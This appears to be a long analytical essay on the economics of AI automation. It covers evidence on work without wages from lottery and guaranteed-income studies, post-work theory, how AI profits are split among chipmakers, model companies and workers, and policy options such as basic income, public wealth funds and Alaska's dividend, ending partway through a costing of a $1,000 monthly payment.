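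Customers' time may limit this growth even if they have plenty of money. An hour of one-to-one tutoring or therapy takes an hour of the client's time. If every adult did such work for 35 hours a week, people would have to receive 35 hours of it per adult each week. Children and people who need constant care could account for many of those hours, and a cook or a tailor can work while the customer is elsewhere. But healthy adults seem unlikely to spend most of a working week with tutors, trainers and therapists.

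Displaced workers may also end up in lower-paid jobs. When American cities adopted mechanical telephone switching between 1920 and 1940, the number of local operators fell by 50–80% within a decade, according to research that Autor and colleagues cite. In the interview with Patel, Imas says the operators found other work, but at lower pay and mostly in jobs that underused them.

Retraining might help, though the evidence comes from much milder changes than full automation. Autor and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that adding new skills to vocational courses improved workers' prospects, especially in occupations affected by new technology. They also studied US counties where the government financed large factories during the Second World War. People who had jobs in those counties in 1940 were 0.4 percentage points more likely than similar people elsewhere to be in new kinds of work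 by 1950. This effect is small compared with the roughly 7% of all workers who were in new work, and it came from employers who needed people, not from training alone.

Developers have some advantages in switching to new work. Such work goes disproportionately to educated people, and people already doing new work in 1940 were more than twice as likely as others to be doing it in 1950. But workers under 30 are the most likely to do new work and those over 55 the least, so an experienced developer may find the change harder than a recent graduate.

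Even a good retraining course can't raise the pay of the job it leads to. A developer who retrains as a teaching assistant will earn a teaching assistant's wage, and if many others do the same, that wage will fall unless schools get more money to hire them.

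## Would people stop working if they could afford to?

A displaced developer with enough income from other sources wouldn't have to accept a teaching assistant's wage. Keynes thought people in that position would still work, but only for a few hours a day.

### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years, which takes growth of only 1.4% to 2.1% a year. He expected that people would by then have met their absolute needs, the needs they feel regardless of what their neighbours have. He thought most would still want something to do, so he suggested sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

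He was right about income. Crafts (2022) calculates in *The 15‐Hour Week* that British output per person in 2011 was just over five times its 1931 level. But British men still averaged about 35 hours of paid work a week over the year, down from 48 in 1931.

Over a longer period the fall is larger. According to Our World in Data (2024), average annual hours per worker in today's rich countries fell from 2,700–3,500 in the late nineteenth century to 1,300–1,800 in recent years. This comparison probably exaggerates the change because, according to the same source, the early figures cover only full-time production workers outside farming, while those from 1950 onwards include everyone with a job.

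Hours per worker also don't account for women moving into paid work. Crafts cites figures showing that, between 1930 and 1970, the average paid week for Americans aged 25 to 54 fell from 44.7 to 40.1 hours for men and rose from 10.1 to 15.7 hours for women. The combined total for an average man and an average woman was therefore about 55 hours in both years.

Much of the free time people gained came in retirement. In 1931, a 20-year-old British man could expect to spend 38.5% of his remaining waking hours in paid work. By 2011, that had fallen to 22.8%. His expected lifetime hours outside paid work rose by 58%, which Crafts thinks is more than Keynes would have predicted. Over two-thirds of that increase fell in retirement. Crafts adds that people work as much as they do before retiring partly to save for a long retirement.

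### Why hours didn't fall further

A pay rise gives people reasons to work both less and more. Someone whose pay goes from $20 to $40 an hour can afford more time off, but each hour off costs $40 in lost pay instead of $20. The economists Gary Becker and Luis Rayo, whom Econlib quotes, argue that Keynes overlooked the second effect because he was thinking of British gentlemen. Much of a gentleman's income came from property, so an afternoon off cost him little.

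Because of that mistake, Keynes's reasoning fits a post-work economy better than it fit the twentieth century. People living on income from machines would be in the gentleman's position. If their wages also fell, as some models of full automation predict, they would give up less pay by taking time off, just as they became able to afford more of it.

People's wants also grew. If a British man's pay had risen in line with output per person, he could have earned the average 1931 income in about seven hours a week in 2011 (35.4/5 ≈ 7). But few people would go back to a house with no fridge or central heating. Keynes conceded that the need to feel superior to others might have no limit. If every family in a town works longer to outbid the rest for houses near the best school, house prices rise but no more children get in.

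In *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, Friedman (2015) argues that working hours have not fallen as far as Keynes predicted mainly because rising inequality has made the typical family's income grow much more slowly than the average. This explanation fits the United States since the 1970s better than the decades before, when incomes were becoming more equal.

Some jobs have also become more pleasant. In the early twentieth century, the best-educated men had the most leisure during their careers. By 2014, highly educated British men did slightly more paid work than men with little education (332 minutes a day compared with 318). This might be because they enjoy their work more, or because they are paid more.

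### What people do with money they didn't earn

Lotteries come close to an experiment, since chance decides who gets the money. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) uses official records to track the earnings of about 200,000 Swedish players aged 21 to 64 over the ten years after a draw. It compares people who had the same chance of winning, such as those with equal numbers of tickets in the same draw.

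*How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2024) used tax records on 90,731 Americans who won at least $30,000 in a lottery between 1999 and 2016. It compared winners with people who won in later years. The average win was worth about $8,000 a year for life after tax.

OpenResearch, a non-profit founded with money from Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, ran the largest recent American cash trial. It recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low or moderate incomes in Texas and Illinois. From November 2020, a randomly chosen 1,000 received $1,000 a month for three years, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) reports the results.

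| | Swedish lotteries | US lotteries | OpenResearch trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money received | $140,000 once | $100,000 once | $1,000 a month for three years |
| Change in yearly earnings | −5.5% | −$2,300 (about 7%) | −$1,800 (about 5%) |
| Change in weekly hours | −1.3 | not reported | −1.3 |
| Change in share with a job | −2.0 points | −3.7 points | −4.1 points |

The figure for earnings in the trial includes other income apart from the payments themselves.

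In all three cases people worked less, but most kept working. The Swedish winners began earning less almost immediately, and the effect lasted more than ten years. American winners responded about twice as strongly per dollar. For each extra dollar of unearned income a year, their households earned about 50 cents less. In the OpenResearch trial, households earned about 28 cents less per dollar, partly because recipients' partners also cut their hours.

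Suppose a couple earns $60,000 a year. If they gave up 50 cents of earnings for every dollar of unearned income, they would stop working entirely at $120,000 a year in unearned income. If they gave up 28 cents, they would stop at about $214,000. Both figures hold only if people respond to the last dollar as they do to the first, which nobody has shown.

The effects also differed between groups. In the United States, lottery winners from the poorest quarter of households were more than twice as likely to stop working as those from the richest quarter who won the same amount. In an exploratory comparison from the trial, OpenResearch's *Key Findings* put the fall in employment at roughly 4 percentage points among people under 30 and found no significant effect among those over 30.

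A German trial that paid €1,200 a month for three years seems to contradict the American one, but it was small. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* reports no effect on employment and only a small, statistically insignificant shift towards part-time work. INET Oxford puts the number of recipients at 122, and WU Vienna's *Empirical Research* (2025) mentions data from 107. In a group that size, a fall in employment of 4 percentage points would be about four or five people, too few to distinguish from chance.

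Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, cites the OpenResearch results to support a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no work requirement or means test. Mureithi argues that the results challenge the claim that such payments inevitably make people unwilling to work. The results do challenge that claim for payments of the size and duration studied.

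### What small payments can't test

Few people can live on $12,000 a year in Dallas or Chicago, so most recipients still needed a wage. They also knew the money would stop. A 30-year-old who gave up a career for three years would have had to find a new job at 33, with a gap to explain. Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients looked harder for work in the final year.

Lottery winners can keep their money for life, but they live among people who still have to work. Golosov and colleagues point out that a windfall to one household doesn't change prices or wages. If one night cleaner at a hospital wins the lottery and quits, the hospital hires another at the same wage. But if every cleaner could afford to quit, the hospital would have to raise pay, buy machines or accept dirtier wards. Higher pay would bring some cleaners back, so in this respect the lottery studies may exaggerate how much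 work would stop.

In other respects they may understate it. People enjoy time off more when their friends are off too, and they feel less need to justify not having a job when many of their neighbours don't have one either. Alaska pays nearly all its residents an annual dividend, but the amount ($1,606 in 2019) is too small to test these effects.

The studies also took place in economies where work still paid. A lottery winner who leaves a $50,000 job gives up $50,000 a year. If machines had pushed the wage for that job down to $10,000, the same person would have much less reason to stay. The evidence therefore suggests that modest payments wouldn't lead large numbers of people to quit in today's economy, but it can't show how many would work if wages were low and other income was high.

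### The case for a post-work society

Post-work writers would welcome large numbers of people leaving their jobs, because they think employment itself is part of the problem. In *The Problem with Work* (2011), the political theorist Kathi Weeks asks why people who care about freedom accept so much control by employers. Most workers can't do without an employer, even though they can often switch to a different one. Weeks also objects to treating a job as a moral duty while taking unpaid housework and care for granted. She calls for a basic income and a thirty-hour week with no cut in pay.

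In *Critique of Economic Reason* (1988), the French philosopher André Gorz separates work that people do because the economy requires it from activities they choose for their own sake. He argues that as productivity rises, the required work should be shared so that everyone does less of it. Otherwise, some people will have long hours and high pay while others have no work. The well-paid would then hire the rest to clean, cook and run errands for them, creating what Gorz considered a new class of servants. His warning applies to some of the human services that Imas expects to grow, particularly if a few people own most of the machines.

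For years Gorz opposed an unconditional income because he feared that society would use it to pay people off instead of giving them a share of the work. He changed his mind in the 1990s. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams had no such doubts in *Inventing the Future* (2015). They demand full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income and a weaker work ethic, and think each helps the others. If people can afford to refuse bad jobs, employers have to improve the pay or build machines to do the work.

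This could work well in a warehouse, where robots can already do part of the job. A care home whose residents need human help at night would have to raise wages instead, and residents or taxpayers would have to cover the increase. That might be fair, since the work is now badly paid, but it means the plan depends on how quickly machines become able to do the jobs that people most want to leave.

The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that work is bad for most people and getting worse, and that individuals can't fix this alone. Anyone who refuses to answer emails at midnight, for example, risks losing a promotion to colleagues who do. But he worries more than the others about what would come next. Machines good enough to take people's jobs might also make the scientific discoveries and solve the social problems that could have given people a purpose outside work.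 He favours a life built around games, defined very broadly as setting yourself difficult goals and valuing the skill it takes to reach them. The continued popularity of chess between humans gives this idea some support, though only a small minority of people have ever organised their lives around a game.

### Is automation the problem, and can work disappear?

The historian Aaron Benanav shares many of these hopes, but in *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020) he argues that good jobs became scarce mainly because economies grew more slowly, not because of automation. As with developers, the total number of jobs grows only if output grows faster than productivity. When output grows by 3% a year and productivity by 2%, job growth stops if productivity growth rises to 3%, as it would in a wave of automation, or if output growth slows to 2%.

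Benanav finds that the second description fits recent decades better. So many countries had built factories to sell the same goods that manufacturing growth slowed, and no other sector replaced it as a source of growth. Most people who couldn't find good jobs took insecure, badly paid ones because they couldn't afford to be unemployed for long. He concludes that a society could guarantee everyone the necessities and share out the remaining work without waiting for full automation.

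Benanav's account is strong for the years before 2020, when productivity growth in rich countries was mostly weak, but it describes software since then poorly. By Bessen's figures, output and productivity in US software have grown fast. If AI raised productivity that quickly across the whole economy, Benanav's main evidence against the automation theory would no longer hold.

The philosopher Jean-Philippe Deranty has a more basic objection. In *Post-work Society as an Oxymoron* (2022), he argues that no society can do without work, because it has to feed, house and care for its members. If employment were abolished, people would still have to decide who does this work and on what terms. He also thinks people develop skills and learn to cooperate through work, so they would lose something valuable by giving it up, even if they could.

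Deranty's first point is a strong objection to the idea that all effort will vanish. It is a weaker objection to the idea of an economy in which most adults have no paid job, since parents and volunteers could keep working without wages. Machines that could do every task would weaken it further, although many people would presumably still want to raise their own children. His second point depends on whether people can get the same benefits without an employer.

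### Purpose without a job

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that people would find it hard to give up work because a job supplies five things besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a part in a shared purpose, status, and regular activity. Her evidence began with Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930 and left most families without work. Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that the unemployed villagers did less with their free time, even though they had much more of it. Loans from the village library fell by about half in two years, even after the library stopped charging. Men walked more slowly and struggled to say how they had spent the day.

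The villagers were also very poor, which makes it difficult to separate the effects of losing work from those of losing income. The women had lost their factory jobs too, but they still had households to run, and their days remained full. This suggests that regular, necessary activity mattered, and that it didn't have to come from an employer.

In 2020 an experiment in the same area did the opposite. The regional employment service offered a paid job to every resident who had been out of work for about a year or more. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that participants gained income, security, a better-structured day, more social contact and a stronger sense of being valued. The last three are close to the benefits on Jahoda's list. But participants chose to take the jobs, and they lived in a country where most adults their age were expected to work.

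Retirement helps to separate the lack of a job from the shame of not having one. Retired people have no job, yet Crafts notes that leisure in retirement contributes to high life satisfaction among the elderly. In *Changing Identity* (2014), the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used German surveys to follow people who went straight from long-term unemployment into retirement. Their daily lives need not have changed much, but they became considerably more satisfied. The satisfaction of people who retired from a job changed little on average. The most likely explanation is that nobody expects a retired person to work. If so, part of the misery of unemployment would disappear in a society where having no job was normal.

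Financial security does not seem to ruin people's lives either. Econlife (2023) describes a study of 3,362 Swedish lottery winners that found no fall in well-being 5 to 22 years after the win. But since most Swedish winners keep working, the study is better evidence about wealth than about life without a job.

The OpenResearch trial offers less support for the idea that people will fill their free time with projects of their own. Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure, and Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Recipients were happier in the first year, but this gain had disappeared by the second. However, they gained only an hour or so a week, which is hardly enough to learn an instrument or run a youth club.

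Retired people are also an imperfect model for a whole society. Most can look back on decades of work, and they have friends their age who are free during the day. A 20-year-old who never expects to have a job would need to find status, skills and company elsewhere from the start. Keynes looked for a preview among the rich of his time who had an independent income but no duties or ties, and thought most had "failed disastrously" at using their freedom. He offered no data, and expected everyone else to do better with practice.

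## Who captures the gains so far?

If most people are to live without wages, much of their income will have to come from the profits that machines generate. So far, the largest profits from AI have gone to chipmakers. The companies that build the models have fast-growing sales but little or no profit. AI seems to have raised developers' pay only slightly, and mainly for those with experience. Customers may have gained a great deal, but company accounts don't show how much.

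### One researcher's AI bill

OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the list prices charged to outside customers, according to figures the company published in November 2026. Over 230 working days, that comes to $552,000, about four times the median annual wage of US computer and information research scientists, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics put at about $141,000 in May 2024. OpenAI pays its researchers far more than that median, and some earn more than $552,000 when company shares are included.

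OpenAI's direct cost of using its own models, however, is the compute, not the list price. PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 expected to price AI* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, was about 44% in the second quarter of 2026. At that margin, the researcher's AI would cost about $309,000 a year to run. But if OpenAI is short of chips, the researcher is using compute it could have sold, so the true cost is closer to the list price.

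List prices also fall quickly, by a factor of thirteen a year on Epoch AI's estimate, so a year later the same work might cost about $42,000. The bill has grown anyway because researchers keep using more. Emberson measures that growth at list prices in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Three more doublings would bring the daily bill to $19,200, so this pace can't last long.

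A large AI bill doesn't show that the AI did an equally large amount of useful work. OpenAI's *the work now within reach* puts agents' effort in its research organisation at 3.1 workdays for every human workday in August 2026. In this measure, a day an agent spends on a failed experiment presumably counts as much as one that leads to a discovery.

### Model companies and chip makers

Profits are spread very unevenly along the AI supply chain. In the table, Anthropic's results come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The results for NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, are those it announced in November. OpenAI's figures come from accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron made public and the Financial Times verified, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors).

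| | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | −$20.9 billion | −$160 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −$3 |
| NVIDIA, quarter to 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion | +$77.5 billion | +$67 |

Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. That was more than OpenAI received from all its customers, and investors covered the difference. Some of the spending was on research for future models, so the loss doesn't mean that OpenAI sold every answer below cost. But customers would probably pay more, or get weaker models, if OpenAI's investors insisted on a profit now.

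Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. Its loss includes $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that its revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier, although growth has slowed. The revenue figure somewhat overstates what Anthropic receives because, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *Anthropic, First Read*, it includes the cut that cloud companies take from sales through their marketplaces.

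Suppose a firm pays an AI company $100. At PitchBook's margin, running the models costs $56. If half of that pays for NVIDIA's hardware, a share invented for illustration, NVIDIA receives $28 and makes an operating profit of about $19. The AI company has $44 left, but it must use this to pay its staff and train its next model, which also takes a lot of compute.

NVIDIA can charge so much because AI companies want more chips than the industry can make, and few other chips are as good. This could change. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), NVIDIA expects its gross margin to slip from 74.8% to 71–72% in the next quarter. It has also raised its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion, so if demand for AI fell, it might have to pay for parts it couldn't use.

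Scarcity also helps the owners of data centres. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments, which it says costs significantly more than similar compute under multi-year contracts. If that compute had been 12% cheaper, Anthropic would have made a small profit. It has now signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Long contracts move risk from the data centre's owner to the AI company, which still owes the money if its customers leave, but the owner still bears the risk that the AI company can't pay.

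### Employers and their customers

Suppose AI that costs $10,000 a year lets a developer produce software worth an extra $40,000 a year. If nothing else changes, the employer keeps the remaining $30,000. But if its rivals buy the same AI and cut their prices, it has to cut its own, and its customers get most of the $30,000. If the rivals try to hire the developer instead, some of the $30,000 goes to the developer as higher pay.

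Company accounts don't separate profits due to AI from other profits, so they can't show which of these is most common. There may have been few gains to divide, since Chen and Stratton found little or no increase in finished software.

Firms' spending suggests that they expect to gain more from AI. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) adds that most of the revenue comes from charges based on how much text and other data the models process, with a smaller part from subscriptions, so many of these firms could have cut their bills by using Claude less. Some may be experimenting or afraid of falling behind,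 but it would be odd for so many to spend so much more on something they thought was worthless.

### Why falling prices favour customers

How much an AI company can charge depends on what else its customers could use. If two companies sell equally good models, each can win the other's customers by charging slightly less, so prices fall until neither earns much more than its costs.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit prices. Suppose an open-weight model does a job for $2 but leaves mistakes that take $80 of a developer's time to fix, while a closed model makes no mistakes. A firm would pay up to $82 for the closed model. Once the open-weight model stops making those mistakes, the firm won't pay more than $2 for the closed one. This can happen quickly. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that frontier performance became available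 on consumer hardware within a year. The same list reports that the price of equally good AI fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, which Epoch AI reads as a sign of greater efficiency and stronger competition.

Falling prices can leave suppliers with a small share of a large gain. If a customer pays $13 for AI to do a job worth $50 to them, they gain $37. If the price falls to $1, they gain $49, and the AI company has to sell thirteen times as many jobs to keep the same revenue.

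Whether it can do so depends on the price elasticity of demand. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* put this just above 1 for AI models in the short run. If it is 1.1, a thirteenfold price cut raises use by a factor of

13^1.1 ≈ 16.8,

but spending by a factor of only 13^0.1 ≈ 1.29. Customers get almost seventeen times as much AI for 29% more money. If the elasticity is 0.9 instead, spending falls by 23%.

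Computers' share of US income has shrunk since about 2000, which fits the second pattern. Jones attributes the decline to rapidly falling prices. AI hasn't reached that stage. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year while the price of a given capability fell steeply, so use must have grown even faster. Customers also keep moving to newer models, and the price of the best model can stay high while last year's abilities become cheap. Suppliers' share of the gains could start to shrink when most customers will pay little extra for the newest model, or when chips stop being scarce.

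### Who gets the pay rises?

Workers can claim part of the gain if employers have to compete for them. Advertised pay in the US occupations most exposed to AI has risen by about 46% since 2021, compared with 25% in the least exposed, according to data from the job site Indeed reported in Tech Times UK's *AI Is Cutting Jobs While AI-Exposed Pay Rises* (2026). InContext's *Is AI affecting Indiana's labor market?* finds a similar difference in Indiana.

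Most of the gap probably has other causes. After accounting for changes in the mix of jobs, Indeed finds that exposed jobs gained only 5.7% in advertised pay after ChatGPT's release. The estimate falls to 4.7% when Indeed follows the same job titles over time, and to a statistically insignificant 2.4% when it also accounts for the experience employers ask for. The median US software developer earned about $133,000 in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so a premium of 2.4% to 5.7% would be worth about $3,200 to $7,600 a year.

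These figures measure the pay employers advertise rather than what people earn, which may partly explain why the Apollo study found slower pay growth in the most exposed occupations. They are also not adjusted for inflation. In June 2026, posted wages across all US jobs were up 2.4% on a year earlier while prices were up 3.5%, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), so the average advertised wage bought about 1% less.

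Advertised pay appears to have risen most for senior jobs and least for entry-level ones, although Indeed calls this pattern only suggestive. Employers also mostly seek experienced developers, with senior positions making up 69.3% of software development postings in the first quarter of 2026 (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026).

Average pay can therefore rise while developers as a group receive less. Suppose a firm employs six experienced developers at $150,000 and four juniors at $90,000. It gives the experienced developers a 5% raise and doesn't hire anyone to replace two juniors who leave. Average pay rises 12%, from $126,000 to about $141,000, but the firm's total wage bill falls 11%, from $1.26 million to about $1.13 million.

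AI may not be the main reason employers can be so choosy. The gap in job postings between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs opened before ChatGPT's release and stopped widening after 2023, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Federal Reserve's blog. If AI were gradually displacing workers, the gap would probably have kept growing.

### The labour share

The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labour share in US business outside farming at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Other definitions give higher figures. Jones's model, for example, starts with 38.2% of income going to capital, which leaves 61.8% for labour.

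Most of the decline happened too early for recent AI to have caused it. On the Bureau's measure, the share fell from about 63% in 2000 to about 57% by 2016.

AI's part in the rest is probably small. In Meng and Chen's worst case, AI would have cut employment by about 1.8%. If output and pay rates stayed the same, that would lower the labour share by only one percentage point. Four quarters of profit like NVIDIA's latest would total $310 billion, or about 1% of US output. If all of that were extra income for capital, it would lower the labour share by roughly half a point. These are rough estimates of the effect AI could have had, not evidence that it has had one this large, and they leave out profits at other companies.

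### Who owns the suppliers?

Millions of people own NVIDIA shares through pension and index funds, but most own very little. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest tenth of American households hold close to nine-tenths of the shares and mutual funds that households own. NVIDIA returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in its latest quarter, mostly by buying back shares, which tends to raise the value of those that remain. Its next dividend is 25 cents a share, so a household with ten shares will receive $2.50.

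The model companies have had far fewer owners. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation about 26%, and employees and other investors the rest. PitchBook cites a valuation of $965 billion for Anthropic before its planned public offering. The rise in value so far has gone to Anthropic's founders, staff and private investors, and people who buy shares after the offering will gain only if the shares rise above the price they paid.

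Owning shares in Anthropic brings little control over it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a company set up by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, through a single share with no claim on profits. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic generally chooses a majority of the board. This arrangement could let Anthropic put its public mission ahead of profit, but it doesn't spread the profits more widely.

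Some part-owners of AI companies also supply them. Google holds a stake in Anthropic, which has committed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud services. Google can gain from these payments as Anthropic grows, even if Anthropic never makes much profit.

### Countries without AI companies or chip makers

Most countries have neither a leading AI company nor a maker of advanced chips, but they can still gain as customers. Suppose a hospital in Kenya pays local developers $50,000 a year to maintain its software, and replaces them with an AI service that costs $10,000. The hospital saves $40,000, the developers lose $50,000, and $10,000 goes abroad. Kenya as a whole gains if the developers find other work that pays them more than $10,000 in total. It also gains if the hospital buys software it could not afford before, because no local developer loses income.

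The risk is greater for countries that sell software work abroad. If an American bank replaces a team in India with AI, India loses the team's pay and the bank gets the saving. Raymond and Dillon's study can't show whether this is happening, because its data end before coding agents became common.

Open-weight models reduce this dependence, because a country can run them without paying an AI company. But the country still needs chips, which it may not be able to buy. In its latest forecast, NVIDIA assumes no sales of data-centre computing products to China. A few other countries earn money further up the supply chain. Taiwan manufactures NVIDIA's most advanced chips, South Korea makes much of the memory they need, and the Netherlands builds the machines that print the circuits.

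Companies pay most of their tax where they report their earnings, so other countries will find it hard to tax the largest profits from AI. If AI pushed down wages in Kenya, the government would lose income tax just as more people needed its help, while much of the profit from the AI would be in California.

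## How could people live without wages?

People without wages can live on tax-funded cash payments from the government, or on income from assets they own themselves or through the state. Proposals for a post-work economy differ mainly in how they combine the two.

### The main proposals

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), an essay for Epoch AI, ranks the proposals by how much control they give citizens over the capital that would produce most income. Philanthropy gives them none, since the owners of the machines can stop paying whenever they choose. With a universal basic income, citizens influence companies only by electing the politicians who tax and regulate them. A public wealth fund makes the state a shareholder, so it can vote on company decisions and collect dividends even if the company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives each citizen shares of their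 own. Citizens would have the most control if they held "kill switches" that could turn off some of the machines, much as workers withdraw their labour in a strike.

The ranking leaves out grants of compute, which would give each citizen some AI computing capacity to use or sell. It also leaves out two measures for people who still have jobs. Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one, and retention incentives reward employers for keeping staff.

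| Proposal | Who pays | Who owns the assets | If AI profits disappoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Taxpayers | Existing owners | The government cuts the payment, borrows or taxes something else |
| Public wealth fund | Taxpayers, or companies that hand over shares | The state | Dividends fall, unless the fund also holds other assets |
| Universal basic capital | As above | Each citizen | Each citizen bears the loss |
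| Compute grants | The state or AI companies | Usually the companies | The grant probably sells for less |
| Wage insurance | Taxpayers or employers | Existing owners | Other taxes have to cover the cost |
| Retention incentives | Taxpayers | Existing owners | Other taxes have to cover the cost |

AI companies' profits could disappoint because AI does less than investors expect. More people would then keep their jobs, and fewer would need help. Profits could also disappoint if AI works very well but competition passes most of the gain to customers. Many people might then lose their wages while AI companies earned little that a government could tax. Goods would be cheaper, so each government payment would buy more, but the money would have to come from a broader tax.

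In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to start with wage insurance, training grants and tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs. If AI permanently lowers demand for labour, he would add long-term support such as a basic income, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains (profits from selling assets). Anthropic's companion page of the same name ties measures to the unemployment rate. At around 5%, Anthropic would open publicly supported investment accounts to more people and let those accounts hold stakes in AI companies. At 10%, it would prioritise more generous unemployment insurance. It considers basic income and public wealth funds only for unprecedented unemployment, where it is less certain of the right answers.

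Sam Altman told The Atlantic in May that fixed payments would not be enough, and he now favours "universal basic compute" or public wealth funds, according to Knight's *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (2026). Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* reports that OpenAI's plan for a fund would include citizens who have no investments. The plan also suggests higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls these ideas "early and exploratory", while Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* dismisses them as marketing.

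Elon Musk, whom Knight also quotes, predicts a "universal high income" and says people will have no need to save. He forecasts abundance but doesn't say who would pay this income or who would own what produces it. However rich a country becomes, somebody has to transfer income to people who own nothing.

A compute grant that gives people a fixed amount of AI work would lose value as AI prices fall. Suppose everyone receives AI work that sells for $1,000 a month. If prices keep falling thirteenfold a year, then after one year the same monthly grant will sell for about $77. A fixed share of the world's compute would hold its value better, but people would still have to find buyers for it before they could pay the rent.

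Wage insurance and retention incentives work best when the disruption is temporary. Suppose a developer loses a $130,000 job and takes one that pays $70,000. Insurance that covers half the loss pays $30,000 a year, but it pays nothing to someone who finds no job. Retention incentives become expensive as AI gets cheaper. If a worker costs $100,000 a year and equally good AI costs $60,000, the employer needs a $40,000 tax credit to keep the worker. If the AI's price then falls tenfold, the credit must rise to $94,000, and taxpayers cover almost the entire wage.

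### Alaska's fund

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from a public wealth fund since 1982. Its constitution requires at least 25% of the state's royalties and similar income from oil and other minerals to go into the fund, as Commonwealth North (2026) explains. The fund held $91.9 billion on 30 June 2026, according to APFC (2026), the state corporation that manages it. In October the state began paying nearly 600,000 residents $1,000 each, plus $200 towards energy costs, as *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) reports.

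The fund therefore holds about $153,000 per recipient but pays each only $100 a month. By law, the state can withdraw no more than 5% of the fund's five-year average value each year. APFC's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource* puts that limit at $4.0 billion for the 2027 financial year. The two payments cost about $720 million, or 18% of the limit. Much of the rest pays for public services, and Business Wire notes that the fund now supplies most of the state's unrestricted revenue. Even if Alaska paid out the whole $4.0 billion, each recipient would get only about $556 a month.

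Alaska's politicians decide the size of the dividend, and they have fought over it in every legislative session since 2016, according to Juneau Empire's *This year's Permanent Fund dividend is $1,702*. In 2024 the governor wanted more than $3,000, which would have left a deficit of roughly $1 billion, but residents got $1,702. A year later lawmakers set the dividend at $1,000, as Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reports, although the fund had grown.

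The dividend does not seem to have reduced employment. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska after 1982 with a weighted mix of other states that had previously followed a similar path. The share of people with jobs did not fall, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. One likely reason is that residents spend the dividend in local shops and restaurants, which need more staff as a result.

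Alaska also had an advantage because the state owned much of its oil. Governments don't own AI in the same way, so they would have to tax it, buy shares in AI companies or persuade the companies to hand shares over. A fund that pays the market price for shares makes an unusual gain only if AI does better than investors already expect.

Knight quotes Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, who mentions a fund that would own half of all AI shares. At the $965 billion valuation that PitchBook cited, half of Anthropic would be worth about $480 billion. If the fund paid out 5% of that each year, every US adult would get about $89 annually.

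### What would $1,000 a month cost?

The United States has about 270 million adults, so paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost

270 million × $12,000 = $3.24 trillion a year.

US output is about $31 trillion a year, and the federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 financial year. The payment would therefore equal about 10% of output and 62% of federal revenue.

If the economy doubled, the same payment would take 5% of output. Its share of revenue would depend on wages. Suppose wages make up 60% of output, and the government collects 20% of wages and 12% of all other income. These rates are invented, but they produce roughly the right total:

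0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 12% = 16.8% of output, or $5.2 trillion.

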